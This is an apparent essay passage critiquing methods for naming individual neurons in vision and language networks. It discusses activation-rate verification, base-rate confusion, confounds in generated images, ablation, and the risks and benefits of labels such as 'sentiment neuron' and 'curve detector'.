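1. Select. They keep units whose strongest responses are far above their typical ones, and take the 20 images that activate each unit most.
2. Hypothesize. They crop the images to the region that activates the unit and group similar crops. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, then picks the two best-fitting descriptions for each group from a fixed list.
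3. Verify. An image generator draws new pictures of each description, and the classifier processes them. The activation rate is the share of these pictures for which the unit's value is in the top 1% of its values on ordinary images.

One unit in ResNet-18, for example, was given the names "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Its activation rate was 0.26 on pictures of the first and 0.98 on pictures of the second, so the method would drop the first name and keep the second.

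For ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' names had an average activation rate of 86%. Names from CLIP-Dissect, one of the methods Yan and colleagues tested, averaged 58% with the same list of descriptions. However, Ji and colleagues discard names with a rate below the initial average and then recalculate the average. If four names have rates of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, their average is 0.7. Discarding the first two raises it to 0.9, although no name has become more accurate. Without the verification stage, the average was 73%. This figure is better for comparing how well the methods generate names, though skipping units that have no clear preference may still raise it.

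Measuring the activation rate tests what activates a unit, since the researchers change the input and record the response. This improves on looking at the images that suggested the name, because the generated pictures are new. But the rate is the probability of activation given the concept, and a reader who sees the unit active wants the probability of the concept given activation. Suppose curly coats appear in 0.2% of ordinary images, and the unit, by definition, exceeds its threshold in 1% of ordinary images. Even if it does so for 98% of curly coats, these account for only 0.98 × 0.2 / 1, or about 20%, of its strong responses. The other 80% might come from sheep, carpets or anything else.

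Generated pictures can also contain things the description doesn't mention. A picture of a dense, curly coat will probably show a dog, and the unit may be responding to the dog's face. Adding pictures of smooth-coated dogs and of curly coats without dogs would help show whether the unit responds to the coat or the face.

Ji and colleagues removed single units and measured accuracy for each class to see what the units cause. In ResNet-50, they describe a unit that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Removing it lowered accuracy mostly for cats and related animals, and they report a similar pattern in a second classifier. This short experiment supports a role in recognising cats, but removing a unit that responded to cats' fur could produce the same losses. Calling this one a "cat-eye unit" therefore requires both the activation test, which shows what it responds to, and the ablation, which shows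 which classes it affects.

### The defence of names

Researchers need names. Few people would remember a result about unit 2,000 of an old network, and an unnamed unit is hard to compare with a similar one in another model. A name can also make a hypothesis easier to challenge. Donnelly and Roegiest knew what to test partly because the name "sentiment neuron" implied such a clear claim, and the method of Ji and colleagues can reject a name only once someone has proposed it.

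Mitchell argues that words such as "read" and "understand" can mislead the public when applied to AI programs, even if experts mean them only as shorthand. The words can also shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. For named neurons, this second risk seems greater. A researcher who has called a unit "emotionality" will tend to notice the emotional sentences among its top examples and treat the rest as noise. Because a short name spreads more easily than the paper that qualifies it, revising the name later helps only if the correction reaches the people who use it.

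Names hold up better when they describe an operation narrow enough to test. Wang and colleagues checked directly that the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit copy names, and the label doesn't imply that the heads understand who received the drink. It also doesn't imply that no other head can copy names, so it remained accurate after backup heads were discovered. "Curve detector" is a similarly narrow label, and Olah and colleagues could build working curve detectors by hand from their account of how the originals work.

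The name "sentiment neuron" has held up in part. The unit tracks the sentiment of recent text, and fixing its value affects what the network writes, but the idea that it holds nearly all the network's information about sentiment has failed. The effect of "knowledge neurons" on the model's answers has held up, but the word "knowledge" is still disputed. "Emotionality" has neither held up nor failed, since the post reports only a prediction and a label.
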